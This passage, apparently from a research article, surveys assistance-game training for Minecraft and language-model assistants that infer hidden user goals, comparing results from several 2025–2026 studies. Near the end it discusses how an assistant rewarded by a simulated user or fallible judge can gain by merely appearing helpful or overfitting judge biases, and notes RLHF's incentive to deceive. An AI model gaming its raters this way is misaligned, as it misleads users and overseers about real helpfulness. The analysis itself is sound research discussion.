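Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants in two stages that resemble the training of a language model. They first pretrained a network on 10,000 simulated building episodes to predict the human's next action without seeing the goal. They then fine-tuned it to copy an experienced Minecraft player in the role of assistant, and tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best one.

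This comparison used a more realistic simulated human, piKL. The behaviour-cloned model it replaced predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes, against 80% for real people. piKL uses the cloned policy as the starting point for a tree search that looks for rewarding actions. It completed 75% in ten minutes and predicted people's actions almost as well as the cloned model.

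| Assistant | Human's place and break actions | Goal built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant likely failed because it had too little data. The expert it copied appeared in only nine recorded episodes, all by the same player. AssistanceZero's policy also learns by imitation, but from millions of decisions. The imitation gap does not explain the failure, because the expert could not see the goal either. I think the result reflects the value of plentiful, well-matched labels more than the merits of imitation as an objective.

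Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an assistant trained by RLHF in the comparison. They explain that people would struggle to judge individual actions in Minecraft, since more than half are movements. They also argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive that is present in RLHF, because the reward depends on the true goal instead of an annotator's impression, but this experiment did not test that claim.

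### Tests with people

Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. The first build was practice. They then built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with a human expert, in varying order and without being told which assistant they had.

On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert, with 90% confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5 points. Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They praised how it responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often break the others. In this small sample, the benefit carried over from simulated partners to real ones.

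### When the human model is wrong

The assistant interprets evidence through the human model, so an error in that model can lead it to the wrong goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an example in which a human wants one of two block shapes and can place the next block at the side or on top. Suppose both shapes are equally likely, and the assistant expects the human to choose the side 90% of the time for one shape and 30% for the other. A block at the side then raises its belief in the first shape from 50% to 75%. But if this person always starts at the side, the belief should have stayed at 50%.

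In Minecraft, assistants trained with reward-maximising simulated humans did worst when paired with other human models. These simulated humans built far faster than people do and predicted people's actions poorly. Assistants trained with piKL simulated humans generally did best.

Fixing the human model also leaves part of the assistance game unsolved, because a real user learns what the assistant understands and may change how they communicate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interaction in which both sides learn, and gives efficient algorithms that provably approach the best joint policies. In that model, the human acts based on the hidden goal and the assistant responds to that action, which is a much simpler exchange than building a house.

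### Language-model assistants with hidden goals

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply assistance games to language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would simulate the user, and another would use the description to check whether the assistant had completed the task. Several projects have used parts of this setup, though with different training algorithms.

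Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, trained assistants to write a program from an incomplete description. A simulated user could see a reference solution and answer questions about it for up to ten rounds. An assistant with 8 billion parameters solved 6.9% of the tasks without conversation and 22.4% with conversation before further training.

| Training on stored conversations | Tasks solved |
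|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic cannot see the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic sees the reference solution | 40.4% |

SWEET-RL's critic is a network that scores each of the assistant's messages. It can use the hidden solution because the final policy doesn't need the critic. Zhou and colleagues did not test PPO, which requires fresh conversations.

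SWEET-RL uses the critic's scores to sort candidate messages into better and worse ones, then trains the policy to prefer the better ones. Because this training uses only the order of the scores, it can undervalue questions. In the running example, a critic given r1 ranks answer A, worth 1, above asking, worth 0.9 after the penalty. Given r2, it ranks asking above A. A therefore ranks above asking for 60% of users, although its mean return is only 0.6, compared with 0.9 for asking. Averaging each message's scores across users before comparing messages would avoid this.

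Another way to get a clearer training signal is to reward information gathering directly. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards each turn by how much it raises the model's probability for the hidden answer, and trains with a version of GRPO that computes a separate advantage for each turn. In a preliminary test, success improved consistently when the question chosen from eight candidates was the one that raised this probability the most. Choosing questions this way requires knowing the answer, so it is suitable only for training. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) separates inferring what the user wants from carrying it out, and attributes much of the decline in long conversations to the inference step.

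The quality of the simulated user matters for language models too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train assistants that could not see the user's intent, but the judges that provided the reward could. One assistant trained with a language model instructed to play a user, and its score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In a study with 283 people, however, participants preferred it to the original model only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

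A second assistant was trained with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users, and people preferred it to the original model 58.1% of the time. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator led to a significant improvement, but using larger role-playing simulators did not. A close relative of PPO can therefore train a useful assistant when the goal is hidden. One possible reason is that pretraining already gives a language model a good deal of information about what users tend to want, whereas the Minecraft assistants had to learn this during training.

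*CollabLLM* (2025) reports a better result from simulated conversations. It rewards a response for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time participants spent by 10.4%.

Whether the assistant still has an incentive to mislead depends on where its reward comes from. In Minecraft, the edit distance measures progress exactly. A language-model judge can make mistakes even if it is given the hidden goal. Suh and colleagues used different judges for their benchmark tests because an assistant can overfit to the biases of its training judges. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the assistant maximises its average rating over the turns of a conversation. If the simulated user gives the ratings, the assistant can gain by appearing helpful, which is the incentive that Laidlaw and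 colleagues wanted to remove.

AssistanceZero assumes that the goal stays the same throughout an episode, but users can change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a POMDP in which, at each turn, the user may add a requirement, revise one or switch to a different task. The assistant then has to work out which earlier messages still apply.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, instead train a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. This training does not require feedback from users or a simulated user. The assistant should leave important decisions to the user, whereas the modified PPO reward in Minecraft favoured taking over the user's work. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the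 time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.
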